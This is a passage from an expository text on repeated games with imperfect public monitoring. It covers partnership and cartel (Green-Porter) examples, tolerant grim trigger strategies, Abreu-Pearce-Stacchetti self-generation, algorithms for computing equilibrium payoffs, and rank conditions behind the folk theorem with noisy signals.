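The fraction is the chance of a false alarm divided by the amount by which a shirk raises the chance of an alarm. *L* can be at most δ*v*, which is what partners lose if they never forgive. Setting δ*v* ≥ (1 − δ)/(*p* − *q*) and rearranging gives the condition δ(3*p* − 2*q*) ≥ 1. Ordinary grim trigger needs exactly the same δ, because forgiveness weakens the punishment and so can deter shirking only where never forgiving already would. If the signal were perfect, with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, the formulas would give the payoff of 2 and the threshold of 1/3 from perfect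 monitoring.

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, the payoff is 1, half of what the partners would get if they could trust each other, and δ must be at least 0.91. If *q* is 0.5 instead, the payoff is 1.75 and a δ of 0.59 is enough. Honest partners have as many bad months in both cases, but shirking now raises the chance of a bad month by 0.4 rather than 0.1, so a punishment a quarter as severe will deter it. If *q* is 0.85 or more and *p* is still 0.9, then 3*p* − 2*q* is at most 1 and no δ below 1 meets the condition. The partners then cannot deter shirking with this signal, however patient they are.

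### Why more patience does not raise the payoff

The discount factor appears in the condition but not in the payoff. For *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, the numbers behind this are:

| δ | Chance that a bad month ends cooperation | Average time until cooperation ends | Payoff with tolerance | Payoff with ordinary grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 53% | 19 months | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 99 months | 1 | 0.18 |
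| 0.999 | 1% | 999 months | 1 | 0.02 |

More patient partners lose more if cooperation ends, so a smaller chance of ending it is enough to deter them from cheating. Breakdowns become less likely in the same proportion as the loss from each one grows, so the expected loss from breakdowns stays the same.

A variant that Wolitzky also mentions makes the cancellation easier to see. The partners shirk for a fixed number of months after every bad month and then start again, instead of risking a permanent breakdown. Shirking once gains a partner 1 and raises the chance of a punishment by 0.1, so the punishment has to reduce the partner's total payoff by about 10. A patient partner loses about 1 in each month of it, which is the relationship's average monthly payoff, so it has to last about ten months. More patience doesn't shorten it. At a δ of 0.99 the exact requirement is eleven months, and the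 payoff is 0.98. The partners then alternate between working for ten months on average and shirking for eleven, even though neither ever cheats.

A subtler plan, such as counting the bad months over a year before reacting, does no better as long as both partners take the same action after every history, which economists call a *strongly symmetric equilibrium*. Let *v* be the best payoff in any such equilibrium, and suppose the partners don't randomise between working and shirking. Both must work in the first month of the best equilibrium, since otherwise they would do better to skip that month. To deter shirking, the payoff they expect after a good signal must exceed the one they expect after a bad signal by a certain amount. The payoff after a good signal can't be higher than *v*, so the whole difference has to come from lowering the payoff after a bad signal. This is the same calculation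 as above, and it gives the same ceiling.

The partners deter shirking by lowering both of their future payoffs, which Wolitzky calls *value destruction*. They have no other way to provide incentives here, because a bad month is equally strong evidence against each of them. Suppose they used *value transfer* instead, with player 1 working alone for player 2's benefit after a bad month. Player 1 would have more reason to work, but player 2 would have a new reason to shirk.

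Uneven arrangements don't raise the total either. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* takes the same partnership with *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1 and considers equilibria in which the partners react only to the public signals. If they don't randomise, their payoffs never add up to more than 2, however patient they are. If they do, each can get about 1.04 by secretly shirking about 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a good month falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when one partner shirks, but to 0.1 when both do. Because the other partner may already be shirking, a shirk raises the chance of a bad month by 0.13 on average rather than 0.1, which makes it easier to detect. The shirking itself cancels most of the gain from better detection.

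The partners can do somewhat better if they also use what they remember of their own actions. A partner who worked this month sees a bad signal 10 per cent of the time if the other worked too and 20 per cent if the other shirked, so the signal is weak evidence of what the other did. A partner who secretly shirked sees a bad signal 20 per cent of the time if the other worked and 90 per cent if the other shirked too, which makes the signal much stronger evidence. Obara (2000), in *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, used such private strategies to construct an equilibrium for the two-signal partnership with higher payoffs than the best symmetric equilibrium based on public signals alone. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that private strategies can also improve efficiency in other repeated games with public signals.

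### Price wars that nobody caused

The firms in Green and Porter's cartel monitor one another through the market price, as the partners do through the monthly result. They agree on restricted outputs and a *trigger price*. If the market price falls below the trigger price while they are colluding, every firm switches to its Cournot output, the quantity it would produce in the one-shot equilibrium, for *T* − 1 rounds. The firms then return to the restricted outputs, whatever the price was during those rounds.

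Let *F* be the chance that the price falls below the trigger when no firm overproduces. Written as an average payoff, Green and Porter's formula for a firm's profit is

Cournot profit + (collusive profit − Cournot profit) × (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)*F*).

This formula also applies to the partnership. Replacing the collusive profit with 2 and the Cournot profit with 0, and setting *F* = 0.1, *T* = 12 and δ = 0.99, gives 0.98 again, the partners' payoff when they shirk for eleven months after each bad month.

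The agreed outputs are an equilibrium only if the extra profit from producing a little more is exactly offset by the increased risk of a price war. In that equilibrium no firm overproduces, and every firm can work this out. So when the price is low, they know that demand was weak, and yet they start a price war. Green and Porter ask why the firms don't overlook the low price, since none of them has cheated. Once a war is under way, no firm gains by being the only one to stop, because its Cournot output is its best reply to the others'. And if the firms did overlook low prices, overproducing would carry no risk, so each of them would do it and the collusion would end.

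The price war hurts every firm because the firms sell an identical product and choose only how much of it to make, so they could not punish a cheater alone even if they suspected one. Competitors who divide a market by region can punish a single cheater, and Green and Porter expect that arrangement to be stable, with no price wars for an outsider to observe.

Economists had usually read a sharp fall in price followed by a recovery as a fight against a new entrant or as the collapse and repair of a cartel. Some concluded that the authorities could leave such industries alone because collusion there kept failing. In Green and Porter's model, price wars sustain collusion, so recurring wars could be a reason to investigate. Green and Porter give a hypothetical example in which a trade association publishes prices weekly, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger each week,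 and *T* equals 11. A war then breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. These numbers are close to Porter's earlier estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

The cartel still has to choose the trigger price and the length of the wars. Levin notes that a lower trigger price means fewer wars but a greater temptation to overproduce, while longer wars deter better but waste more. Porter worked out the best combination in 1983 and found that, even in normal times, the firms should produce somewhat more than a monopolist would and accept a lower profit in return for rarer or shorter wars. Near the monopoly output, a small increase costs the cartel almost nothing but reduces what any firm could gain by adding more.

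### Rare and harsh punishments

Porter also found that the best price war is often one that never ends, according to a 1992 passage by David Pearce reproduced in the blog post *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010). But Porter considered only trigger strategies. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, allowed any symmetric plan and found that a very simple one is among the best. It needs only two quantities and two sets of prices. The firms produce the first quantity until the price leaves the first set, then switch to the second quantity and produce it until the price leaves the second set. After each round, they start either the best symmetric equilibrium or the worst one.

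Pearce's explanation is that a milder punishment has to be triggered by a wider range of prices, and a wider range is worse at telling good behavior from bad. The partnership shows how much this can matter if a bad month can be either poor or disastrous, with these made-up probabilities:

| | Good month | Poor month | Disastrous month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both partners work** | 90% | 9% | 1% |
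| **One partner shirks** | 80% | 14% | 6% |

If the partners punish after every month that isn't good, the false-alarm rate is 0.1 and shirking adds 0.1 to it, so the payoff is 1 as before. If they punish only after disasters, the false-alarm rate is 0.01 and shirking adds 0.05, so the payoff is 2 − 0.01/0.05, or 1.8. Each punishment must be twice as severe as before, because shirking adds half as much to the chance of punishment, and this raises the lowest workable δ from 0.909 to 0.917.

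With more than two signals, patience can raise the payoff, because patient partners can wait to punish until they see the signal that is the strongest evidence of cheating. Once they are patient enough to punish only after disasters, further patience gains nothing, as with two signals.

### Partners who stay inefficient

The ceiling does not depend on limiting partners to a choice between working and shirking. In *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting and with Uniformly Inefficient Equilibria*, Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) let each partner choose any level of effort. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of the two efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and an effort of *a* costs the partner who makes it *ca*². Both see whether the project succeeded, but neither sees the other's effort.

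Radner and colleagues draw their diagram for *c* = 2.8. At that value, each partner exerts an effort of 0.18 in the one-shot equilibrium and gets 0.27. In the best equal outcome, each exerts 0.36 and gets 0.36. They prove that in every equilibrium of the repeated game, at any δ below 1, the partners' payoffs average at most 0.30. Their proof starts from the observation used above for the two-signal partnership, that what follows a success cannot be better than the best equilibrium. Unequal shares don't make efficiency attainable either, because every efficient outcome in which neither partner gets less than 0 gives them an average of at least 0.301.

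At the efficient effort levels, the project fails by chance 29 per cent of the time. By the same calculation as for the tolerant grim trigger, punishing those failures severely enough to keep both partners at that effort would leave each with at most 0.07, less than the 0.27 they get without cooperating. The equilibrium that reaches 0.30 avoids false alarms. Each partner puts in an effort of 1/2, so that the project fails only if one of them does less, and both return to the one-shot equilibrium forever if it fails. Punishment never happens, but to avoid false alarms the partners work harder than is good for them. Even this requires a δ of about 0.98, because the threatened drop from 0.30 to 0.27 is so small.

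Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, showed that partners who do not discount can sustain efficient effort, so the limit does not apply to them. In the example, the best equal payoff is therefore 0.36 when δ is 1, but at most 0.30 for every δ below 1. With two players and observed actions, the best equal payoff does not jump in this way at δ = 1.

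This inefficiency also does not generally occur when only one side's effort is hidden, as when an owner pays a manager. Radner showed in 1985 that patient players in such relationships can get as close as they like to an efficient outcome. Radner and colleagues trace the difference to the need for rewards. A player who risks punishment after bad luck needs something extra after good results to make up for it. An owner can pay the manager's reward out of the owner's share. Two partners whose efforts are both hidden must both be rewarded when the project succeeds, and at an efficient outcome nothing is left over to reward them.

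## How to find every equilibrium payoff under public signals

The ceilings on the partners' payoffs came from arguments about one game at a time, and most of them covered only partners who always act alike. Searching through all the other strategies is impractical, since each partner has more than two million plans for just three months of the game with observed actions. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, who also found the two-quantity plan for cartels, avoid this search in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990) by looking for payoffs rather than strategies.

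### Strategies that use only the public record

When players observe each other's actions, every round begins a game identical to the original one, and everyone knows what has happened so far. When actions are hidden, players no longer share that knowledge. After a bad month, a partner who secretly shirked draws a different conclusion about the other partner than one who worked. If the partners' later behavior depends on what they privately remember, neither can be sure what the other will do next. Levin points out that subgame perfection is little help here, because it tests strategies only from points where nobody is uncertain about the past, and there may be no such points after the first round.

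A *public strategy* depends only on the public signals. In a *perfect public equilibrium* (PPE), all players use public strategies, and these form a Nash equilibrium from every public history onward. Mailath and Morris (2006) consider this the natural requirement and a relatively easy one to check. The players agree on the public record whatever they have privately done, and play after any public record in a PPE is itself a PPE of the original game.

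Restricting attention to PPE excludes fewer payoffs than it might seem. If player 2 reacts only to the public signals, player 1's memory of their own past actions doesn't help predict player 2, so player 1 loses nothing by ignoring it. And a player who never randomises can work out their own past actions from the strategy and the signals. Wolitzky shows that every equilibrium without randomising therefore has the same outcomes as some PPE. The restriction can exclude outcomes only when players randomise, as in the private strategies that Kandori and Obara studied. With three or more players, private memory of past actions can also let some players secretly coordinate their randomising and push another below the minmax payoff, which cannot happen in a PPE.

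### Promises instead of an endless future

Levin compares the repeated game to a contract in which an employer, who cannot see how hard a worker tries, promises a bonus that depends on the result. In the repeated game, the continuation payoff attached to each signal serves as the bonus. No court enforces this payoff, so the players must be willing to deliver it, which means it must be an equilibrium payoff of the same game.

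Let π(y|a) be the probability of signal y when the players choose the combination of actions a, let uᵢ(a) be player i's payoff this round, and let W be some set of payoff combinations. A promise w assigns a point of W to each signal, with wᵢ(y) as player i's part. The actions a are *enforceable* on W if some promise satisfies

(1 − δ)uᵢ(a) + δ Σ π(y|a)wᵢ(y) ≥ (1 − δ)uᵢ(a′) + δ Σ π(y|a′)wᵢ(y)

for every player i and every a′ that differs from a only in player i's action. The sums run over all signals. A payoff combination v is *decomposable* on W if some enforceable a and its promise deliver exactly v:

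vᵢ = (1 − δ)uᵢ(a) + δ Σ π(y|a)wᵢ(y) for every player i.

B(W) is the set of all payoffs decomposable on W. The set W is *self-generating* if every point of W is in B(W), so that promises from W can support each payoff in W.

The tolerant grim trigger gives a set W that contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it can be checked by hand. Here *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, and the public coin counts as part of the signal.

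To support (1, 1), both partners work. The promise is 1 after a good month. After a bad month, it is 1 with probability 0.474 and 0 otherwise. A partner who works gets

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.474) = 1,

and one who shirks gets

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.474) = 1,

so there is no gain from shirking. To support (0, 0), both shirk, and the promise is 0 whatever happens. A partner who works instead gets 0.05 × (−1), which is worse. Both points pass, so the set is self-generating. These few sums replace a check of the strategy after every possible history.

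If (1.2, 1.2) replaces (1, 1), the set fails because promises from it can give each partner at most 1.19 today, not the required 1.2. That maximum comes from using the mildest lottery after a bad month that still deters shirking.

### Why the promises come true

For any payoff v in a bounded self-generating set W, some actions and some promise support v. The players choose those actions in the first round, and the signal then selects a promised payoff. That payoff is also in W, so some actions and some promise support it too, and the players choose those actions in the second round. Repeating this step gives every player an action after every public history, which is a full set of public strategies.

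These strategies give the players an expected payoff of v. For any *T*, v is the expected discounted payoff from the first *T* rounds plus a promised payoff weighted by δᵀ. Since W is bounded, the promised term goes to zero as *T* grows. Enforceability rules out a profitable deviation in any single round, and the one-shot deviation principle extends this to longer deviations. So every payoff in W is a PPE payoff.

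Without the bound, two partners who always shirk could appear to support a payoff of 1 by promising 1/0.9 next month, 1/0.81 the month after, and so on. Each step satisfies the formulas for δ = 0.9, but after fifty months the promised payoff is 194, even though neither partner can average more than 3.

Conversely, the payoffs in any PPE split into the first round's payoff and a continuation payoff for each signal, and those continuation payoffs are themselves PPE payoffs. The set of all PPE payoffs, E, is therefore self-generating. Since E also contains every other bounded self-generating set, it is the largest one, and it satisfies E = B(E).

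### Shrinking toward the answer

This leads to a procedure for computing E. It starts with the set V of all feasible payoffs and finds B(V), the payoffs that the players could support if they could promise any feasible payoff. It then finds the payoffs they could support with promises from B(V), and so on. Players who can promise more can still support every payoff they could before, so no step discards an equilibrium payoff. Wolitzky notes that the sets shrink to exactly E.

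When the partners always act alike, their payoffs form an interval from 0 to some highest value *x*, so the procedure only has to update *x*, which starts at 2. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, each step replaces *x* with (1 − δ) + δ*x*, provided that *x* is large enough for the threat of losing it to deter shirking. At δ = 0.95, *x* falls from 2 to 1.95, then to 1.90, and is within 0.01 of the true answer, 1, after 90 steps.

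At a δ of 0.9, slightly below the threshold of 0.909, the first 21 steps look much the same, and *x* falls to 1.109. But deterring shirking takes a gap of 1.111 between the promises after good and bad months, and the interval is now narrower than that. From then on, only mutual shirking is enforceable, and *x* falls by 10% at each step, leaving only 0 in the limit. After 20 steps the interval still reaches 1.12, so stopping there would wrongly suggest that the partners can cooperate.

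Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin (2003), in *Computing Supergame Equilibria*, guard against this for games with observed actions and a public coin. Their method computes one set that contains every equilibrium payoff and another that contains only equilibrium payoffs, along with strategies that support the second set. If the two sets nearly coincide, both are close to the true set of equilibrium payoffs.

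The shapes computed along the way can become unwieldy, because each step may multiply the number of corners by the number of action combinations. With the partnership's four combinations, ten steps could produce about four million corners. Abreu and Sannikov (2012), in *An Algorithm for Two-Player Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, found that nearly all of this work is unnecessary when two players observe each other's actions. In these games, a corner of the equilibrium set comes either from repeating one action combination forever or from a promise that leaves at least one player only just willing to comply. The final set has at most three corners per action combination, or twelve for the partnership, and their method never keeps more than four per combination at any step. In one of their examples, two firms have three output levels each and a δ of 0.3, and the equilibrium set is a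 hexagon. To reach the payoffs on its efficient edge, the firms have to keep moving among three output combinations.

The computation is harder when signals are noisy. Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, runs the procedure on the partnership's payoffs. A good month has probability 2/3 if both partners work, 1/2 if one does and 1/4 if neither does. Seventeen steps took about 64 hours. Dropping corners that have little effect on the outline cut the time to about ten minutes but made the result somewhat less accurate. For any δ up to 0.8, the only equilibrium payoff is the one from both partners shirking.

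At a δ of 0.9, a larger set was left after 44 steps, when its area was changing by less than 0.005 a step. With these probabilities, 3*p* − 2*q* is exactly 1, so partners who always act alike can't cooperate at any δ below 1. Any payoff above 0 would have to come from uneven arrangements, such as taking turns to work alone. But the procedure works by shrinking a set that contains every equilibrium payoff, so the partners may not be able to attain the payoffs above 0 that remain.

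Karabegovic also studies two firms with three output levels and four signals. At the same δ of 0.9, the computed set of equilibrium payoffs contains almost all the feasible, individually rational payoffs. The four signals give a separate noisy measure of each firm's output, which the partnership's two signals can't provide.

### What more patience does

If W is *convex*, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points, greater patience never removes a payoff. Suppose promises w(y) support v at δ, and v is itself in W. At a higher discount factor δ′, the players can promise v + κ(w(y) − v) instead, where

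κ = δ(1 − δ′) / (δ′(1 − δ)).

This moves every promise closer to v, by just enough to keep the same balance between this round's temptation and the later loss. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 makes κ about 0.19. In the tolerant grim trigger, this cuts the chance that a bad month ends cooperation from 53 per cent to 10 per cent, as in the earlier table. W has to be convex so that it contains the new promises, which lie between v and the old ones. E is convex if the players can toss a public coin to choose between two equilibria.

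A particular strategy can still stop being an equilibrium when players become more patient. Levin describes a strategy in which partners work after every good month and shirk after every bad one. Suppose the probability of a good month is 0.95 if both work, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. In the partnership, the strategy is an equilibrium only for δ between about 0.57 and 0.61. Below that range, partners won't work even after a good month. Above it, a partner who is supposed to shirk would rather work alone, because that raises the chance of returning to cooperation from 10 to 50 per cent. At δ = 0.7, the partners can still obtain the same payoffs, but they need another strategy, such as a tolerant grim trigger.

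Without a public coin, the set of equilibrium payoffs may not be convex. Suppose δ is 1/3 and the players switch between two outcomes on a fixed schedule. The first round carries 2/3 of the total weight, so no schedule can split the weight evenly between the outcomes. Patient players can usually fill such gaps by alternating, but Yamamoto's *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) presents a game in which the equilibrium set is not convex however large δ is. In that game, the set of payoffs that players can reach without randomising does not steadily expand as δ rises either. According to Wolitzky, the coin makes no difference in the limit as δ approaches 1, provided that the limiting set has full dimension.

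The promised future payoffs that keep a randomising player exactly indifferent depend on the precise value of δ, as did the rewards for randomised punishments under perfect monitoring. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* finds that ruling out this dependence on an exact δ excludes more equilibria as monitoring gets worse, because randomising becomes more important.

### What better signals do

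One signal is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it by adding noise to the other, without knowing anything more about the players' actions. For example, if a clerk mistakenly records one good month in twenty as bad, the clerk's record is a garbling of the true result. Kandori (1992) proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that replacing a garbling with the better signal never shrinks, and may expand, the set of payoffs that players can get in equilibrium without randomising.

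A more precise public signal never shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs, because players can imitate the noise in the less precise one. After each true signal, they promise the average of the continuation payoffs that the clerk's noisy records would have led to, weighted by the probability of each record. This leaves everyone's incentives unchanged. The average must itself be an available continuation payoff, so the argument again relies on the payoff set being convex.

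If the partnership's clerk misrecords one good month in twenty, the probabilities *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8 fall to 0.855 and 0.76, and the best payoff for partners who always act alike falls from 1 to 0.47. If the clerk misrecords one in ten, these partners cannot cooperate at any δ. Lumping poor and disastrous months together is also a garbling, and it lowered the payoff from 1.8 to 1 in the earlier example.

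### Promises at the corners

With a public coin, the players only need to promise payoffs at the corners of the equilibrium set. They can replace any other promise with a lottery over the corners that has the same average, which changes nobody's incentives. For example, the tolerant grim trigger replaces a promise of 0.474 with a coin toss between 1 and 0.

If the players have no coin but the signal varies continuously, as a market price does, small variations in the signal can serve the same purpose. This is why the optimal cartel needs only its best and worst equilibria. When there are only a few signals and no coin, the players may need continuation payoffs away from the corners. Pearce and colleagues also proved the stronger result that, under certain conditions, the continuation payoffs in an efficient equilibrium must be at the corners after every history.

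How much this result simplifies the problem depends on the shape of the payoff set. If players always act alike, the set is an interval, so a promised payoff reduces to the probability of getting the better endpoint. In two or more dimensions, the set may have many corners, and Wolitzky considers the result less useful for pencil-and-paper work, though still useful for computation.

### Many solutions to one equation

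The equilibrium set solves the equation W = B(W), but so does the set containing only (0, 0), the payoff from mutual shirking. If both partners will shirk from tomorrow on whatever the signal, neither has a reason to work today, so both shirk and the payoff is (0, 0) again. The algorithm finds the largest solution because it starts from the set of all feasible payoffs. If it started from (0, 0) alone, it would stay there however patient the partners were, even if they could observe each other perfectly.

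For one person planning alone with discounting, the corresponding equation has a single solution, because the value of a plan depends only on that person's own later choices. In the partnership, a promise of 1 next month is worth 1 only if both partners will work then, which they will do only if they expect a similar promise for the month after. Because there is no last month, nothing outside the partners' expectations fixes the promise's value. When δ is 0.95, the set containing only (0, 0) and (*x*, *x*) is self-generating for every *x* between 0.55 and 1. Partners who expect 0.7 from cooperating can therefore get 0.7 indefinitely without either of them making a mistake.

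The partners must also share expectations at every point, and the public signal makes this possible. Mailath and Morris note that players use public histories to coordinate what they do next. The partners still have to agree on what the signal means. If one thinks a bad month ends cooperation and the other thinks they should overlook it, the forgiving partner will work alone the next month and get −1.

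## Telling deviators apart: the folk theorem for noisy public signals

Even if partners agree on what happens after a bad month, they cannot tell which of them caused it, so they have to punish both. To avoid that waste, they need a signal that points to one partner more than the other.

### A separate signal for each partner

Wolitzky keeps the payoffs of the partnership and changes only what the partners see. Each month produces two results, one for each partner. A partner's result is good with probability *p* if that partner works and *q* if that partner shirks, whatever the other does. The partners can also pay each other at the end of the month, and both see the payments. Under their strategy, both work every month, and a partner whose result is bad pays the other 1/(*p* − *q*). If either fails to pay, both shirk forever.

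With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, the payment is 10. A partner who works has a bad result in one month out of ten, so pays 1 a month on average, receives 1 a month on average from the other, and keeps the full payoff of 2. A partner who shirks gains 1 but has a bad result twice as often, so pays an extra 1 a month on average, which cancels the gain. A payment slightly above 10 would make shirking strictly worse. A partner who refuses to pay saves 10 once and loses 2 in every later month, so the partners pay if 10(1 − δ) is less than 2, that is, if δ is above 0.8.

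Neither partner ever shirks, yet one pays the other in 18 months out of 100, when exactly one result is bad. These false alarms leave the total at 4 because whatever one partner loses the other gains, which is called value transfer. The evidence against each partner is no better than it was with a single result, since shirking still raises the chance of a bad result from 10 to 20 per cent. But each partner now gets 2 instead of 1, and needs a δ of 0.8 rather than 0.91.

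Worse signals require larger payments, but the payments still waste nothing. If *q* is 0.89, shirking is almost undetectable and the payment has to be 100. The partners will make that payment only if δ is above 0.98, but each partner's average payoff is still 2.

Money alone would not have solved the original problem. With one result for the whole month, each partner has to be 10 worse off after a bad month than after a good one, and two people cannot both lose money to each other. They could burn the money or give it to a stranger, but that would cost them 20 between them in one month out of ten. Each would be left with 1 on average, the same as under the tolerant grim trigger.

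### What the signals have to distinguish

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) gives a general condition under which patient players can rely on transfers. Roughly, the condition is that no player's deviation produces the same signal probabilities as another player's deviation.

Suppose partner 1 pays partner 2 an amount that depends on the signal, where a negative amount means that partner 2 pays. Deterring both partners requires the expected payment to rise by at least 1 if partner 1 shirks and fall by at least 1 if partner 2 shirks. When the only signal is whether the month was good or bad, shirking by either partner changes the probabilities in the same way, so no payment rule can deter both.

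A third signal is enough. Suppose a bad month is either late or over budget, with these made-up probabilities:

| | Good | Late | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| **Partner 1 shirks** | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| **Partner 2 shirks** | 80% | 8% | 12% |

Partner 1 pays 25 to partner 2 after a late month, and partner 2 pays 25 to partner 1 after an over-budget month. If partner 1 shirks, late months become 7 points more likely and over-budget months 3 points more likely, so partner 1's expected net payment rises by 0.07 × 25 − 0.03 × 25 = 1. The same holds for partner 2 with the signals reversed. When both work, the payments cancel on average. A late month is only weak evidence that partner 1 shirked, but it is somewhat more likely when partner 1 shirks than when partner 2 does, so a large enough payment can still deter shirking.

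The formal conditions concern the rank of such tables, meaning the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the remaining ones. For a given combination of actions, player *i*'s table has one row for each action *i* could take while the others keep to theirs, and each row lists the probability of every signal. The combination has *individual full rank* for player *i* if none of these rows is a weighted sum of the others. In that case every deviation by *i* changes the signal probabilities in a distinct way, and some set of promises makes *i* indifferent among all of *i*'s actions.

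For *pairwise full rank*, stack the rows of two players *i* and *j*. Both sets contain the row for everyone following the plan, so the rank of the stacked table can be at most

|*Aᵢ*| + |*Aⱼ*| − 1,

where |*Aᵢ*| is the number of actions that player *i* has. The combination has pairwise full rank for these players if the table reaches this maximum. For the two partners, with two actions each, the maximum is 3. A table cannot have a higher rank than its number of columns, so two signals give at most 2. The original partnership therefore has individual full rank, because a shirk is detectable, but not pairwise full rank. The three-signal table above has rank 3, and so does the table with a separate result for each partner, which has four signals.

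The condition compares players only two at a time, even in a large group. Wolitzky explains that if transfers between players 1 and 2 can deter both from deviating, and transfers between players 2 and 3 can do the same for that pair, then transfers among all three can deter all of them. Three signals might therefore be enough for ten partners with two actions each, as long as no two partners shift the signal probabilities in the same direction by shirking.

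Individual full rank is impossible if players have more actions than there are signals, but they may not need it when each player's realized payoff depends only on the signal and that player's own action. A weaker condition is then enough, called *pairwise identifiability*, which requires the rank of the stacked table to equal the sum of the two players' separate ranks minus 1. If each player has a separate signal that the others' actions do not affect, as in the version with two results, patient players need no rank condition to sustain payoffs that improve on a one-shot equilibrium.

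### The best score in each direction

Partners who can't pay each other money must create incentives through future payoffs, which are limited to what some equilibrium can deliver. The self-generation test checks whether a set of payoffs can support itself, but it doesn't identify which set to try. *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1994) solves this problem for very patient players by looking at the payoff set from one direction at a time.

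A direction is a list of weights λ, one for each player. With weights (1, 1) the score of a payoff combination is the total payoff, with (1, 0) it is player 1's payoff, and with (−1, 0) it is higher the worse player 1 does. For each direction, choose the actions *a* and a bonus *xᵢ*(*y*) for each player and signal so as to maximise the score of *v*, subject to three conditions:

1. Each player's payoff *vᵢ* is the one-round payoff *uᵢ*(*a*) plus the expected bonus.
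2. No player gains by choosing another action, given the bonuses.
3. After every signal, the weighted sum of the bonuses, λ₁*x*₁(*y*) + λ₂*x*₂(*y*) + …, is at most 0.

Under the third condition, the players can move payoff among themselves or destroy it, but cannot create any. In the repeated game, a bonus of *x*(*y*) corresponds to a continuation payoff of

*w*(*y*) = *v* + ((1 − δ)/δ)*x*(*y*).

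Substituting this into the formula for the average payoff cancels δ, so the best score is the solution to a one-round problem that does not depend on how patient the players are.

At every δ, the best score in each direction limits how far out PPE payoffs can lie in that direction. The continuation payoffs that support the farthest PPE payoff are PPE payoffs too, so none lies farther out. The third condition therefore holds, and the farthest payoff can't exceed the best score. The payoffs that satisfy these limits in every direction form a set *M* that contains every PPE payoff. Fudenberg and Levine proved that if *M* has full dimension, the set of PPE payoffs converges to *M* as δ approaches 1.

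When each partner has a separate result, the highest score for the partners' total payoff is 4, because the bonuses are the payments of 10, which always sum to zero. With a single result, both partners' bonuses must be 10 lower after a bad month than after a good one, so neither can gain what the other loses. A bad month happens with probability 0.1 when both work and reduces their combined bonuses by 20. The expected loss is therefore 0.1 × 20 = 2, which lowers the score from having both work to 2.

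Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007), in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, extended the method to sets without full dimension. If the computed set is flat, they restrict the promises to the line or plane that contains it and compute again. This covers partners who always act alike, because their payoffs lie on a line. The best score upwards along that line is 1 each and the worst payoff is 0, which matches the interval found by shrinking the set of feasible payoffs step by step.

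Fudenberg and Levine also applied the method to mergers. In an investment game, two competing capitalists who can each take hidden actions may both become worse off if they merge their firms and split the profits equally, because they can no longer provide incentives by moving profit from one to the other.

### Why patient players lose almost nothing

Transferring payoffs through future play seems wasteful. If partner 1 works alone for a month when both would otherwise have worked, partner 1 loses 3 and partner 2 gains only 1. Every transfer starting from (2, 2) therefore lowers the partners' total payoff, and they cannot reach (2, 2) exactly.

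If the partners instead aim for 1.9 each, they can average this by both working in 90 per cent of months and each working alone in 5 per cent. The payoffs are (−1, 3) when partner 1 works alone and (3, −1) when partner 2 does. Reassigning one of partner 2's solo months to partner 1 therefore moves 4 from partner 1 to partner 2 and leaves the total unchanged, so the required transfer of 10 takes two and a half reassignments. By giving up 0.1 each, the partners create solo months that they can reassign as evidence comes in.

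The stock is limited, though, and a long run of bad luck could use it up. To handle this, the proof draws promises from a disc of radius 1 that fits inside the kite of feasible and individually rational payoffs. The disc's top in the direction (1, 1) is the point (1.9, 1.9). To support that point, both partners work today and get 2 each, a little more than their target. Their average promise can therefore be less than 1.9, by 0.1(1 − δ)/δ each, so it lies just inside the disc. To reward one partner at the expense of the other, the promises must move sideways from this average, parallel to the disc's edge at (1.9, 1.9).

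The incentives require a sideways movement of about 14(1 − δ)/δ. The available room, by Pythagoras's theorem, is about 0.53 times the square root of (1 − δ)/δ. The two compare as follows:

| δ | Movement that the incentives require | Movement that stays in the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.143 | 0.053 |
| 0.999 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0014 | 0.0053 |

When 1 − δ falls to a tenth of its value, the required movement also falls to about a tenth, but the available movement falls only to about a third. The promises begin to fit when δ is about 0.9986. In general, the required movement is of order 1 − δ and the available movement is of order √(1 − δ), so for patient enough players the edge of the disc works as well as a straight line, along which they could transfer payoffs without loss.

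This argument works at any point where the edge is smooth, but fails at a corner. At (2, 2), today's payoff is no higher than the target, so the average promise is also (2, 2), and there is no room to vary the promises on either side. The proof therefore uses a smooth set slightly inside the set to be filled. Points well inside the smooth set are easier, since players can support them with any enforceable actions and small changes in their promises. Each point on the edge has its own threshold for δ, but Fudenberg and colleagues show that finitely many thresholds cover the whole set, so the highest works everywhere. The smooth set is then self-generating, and every point in it is a PPE payoff.

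The disc also shows how much patience the argument can require. With money, a δ of 0.8 was enough to give each partner the full 2. Without money, supporting 1.9 this way requires a δ of 0.9986, although a lower δ might be enough with better-chosen sets. If *q* is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the transfers are a quarter as large and the required δ falls to about 0.978.

### The theorem and its two versions

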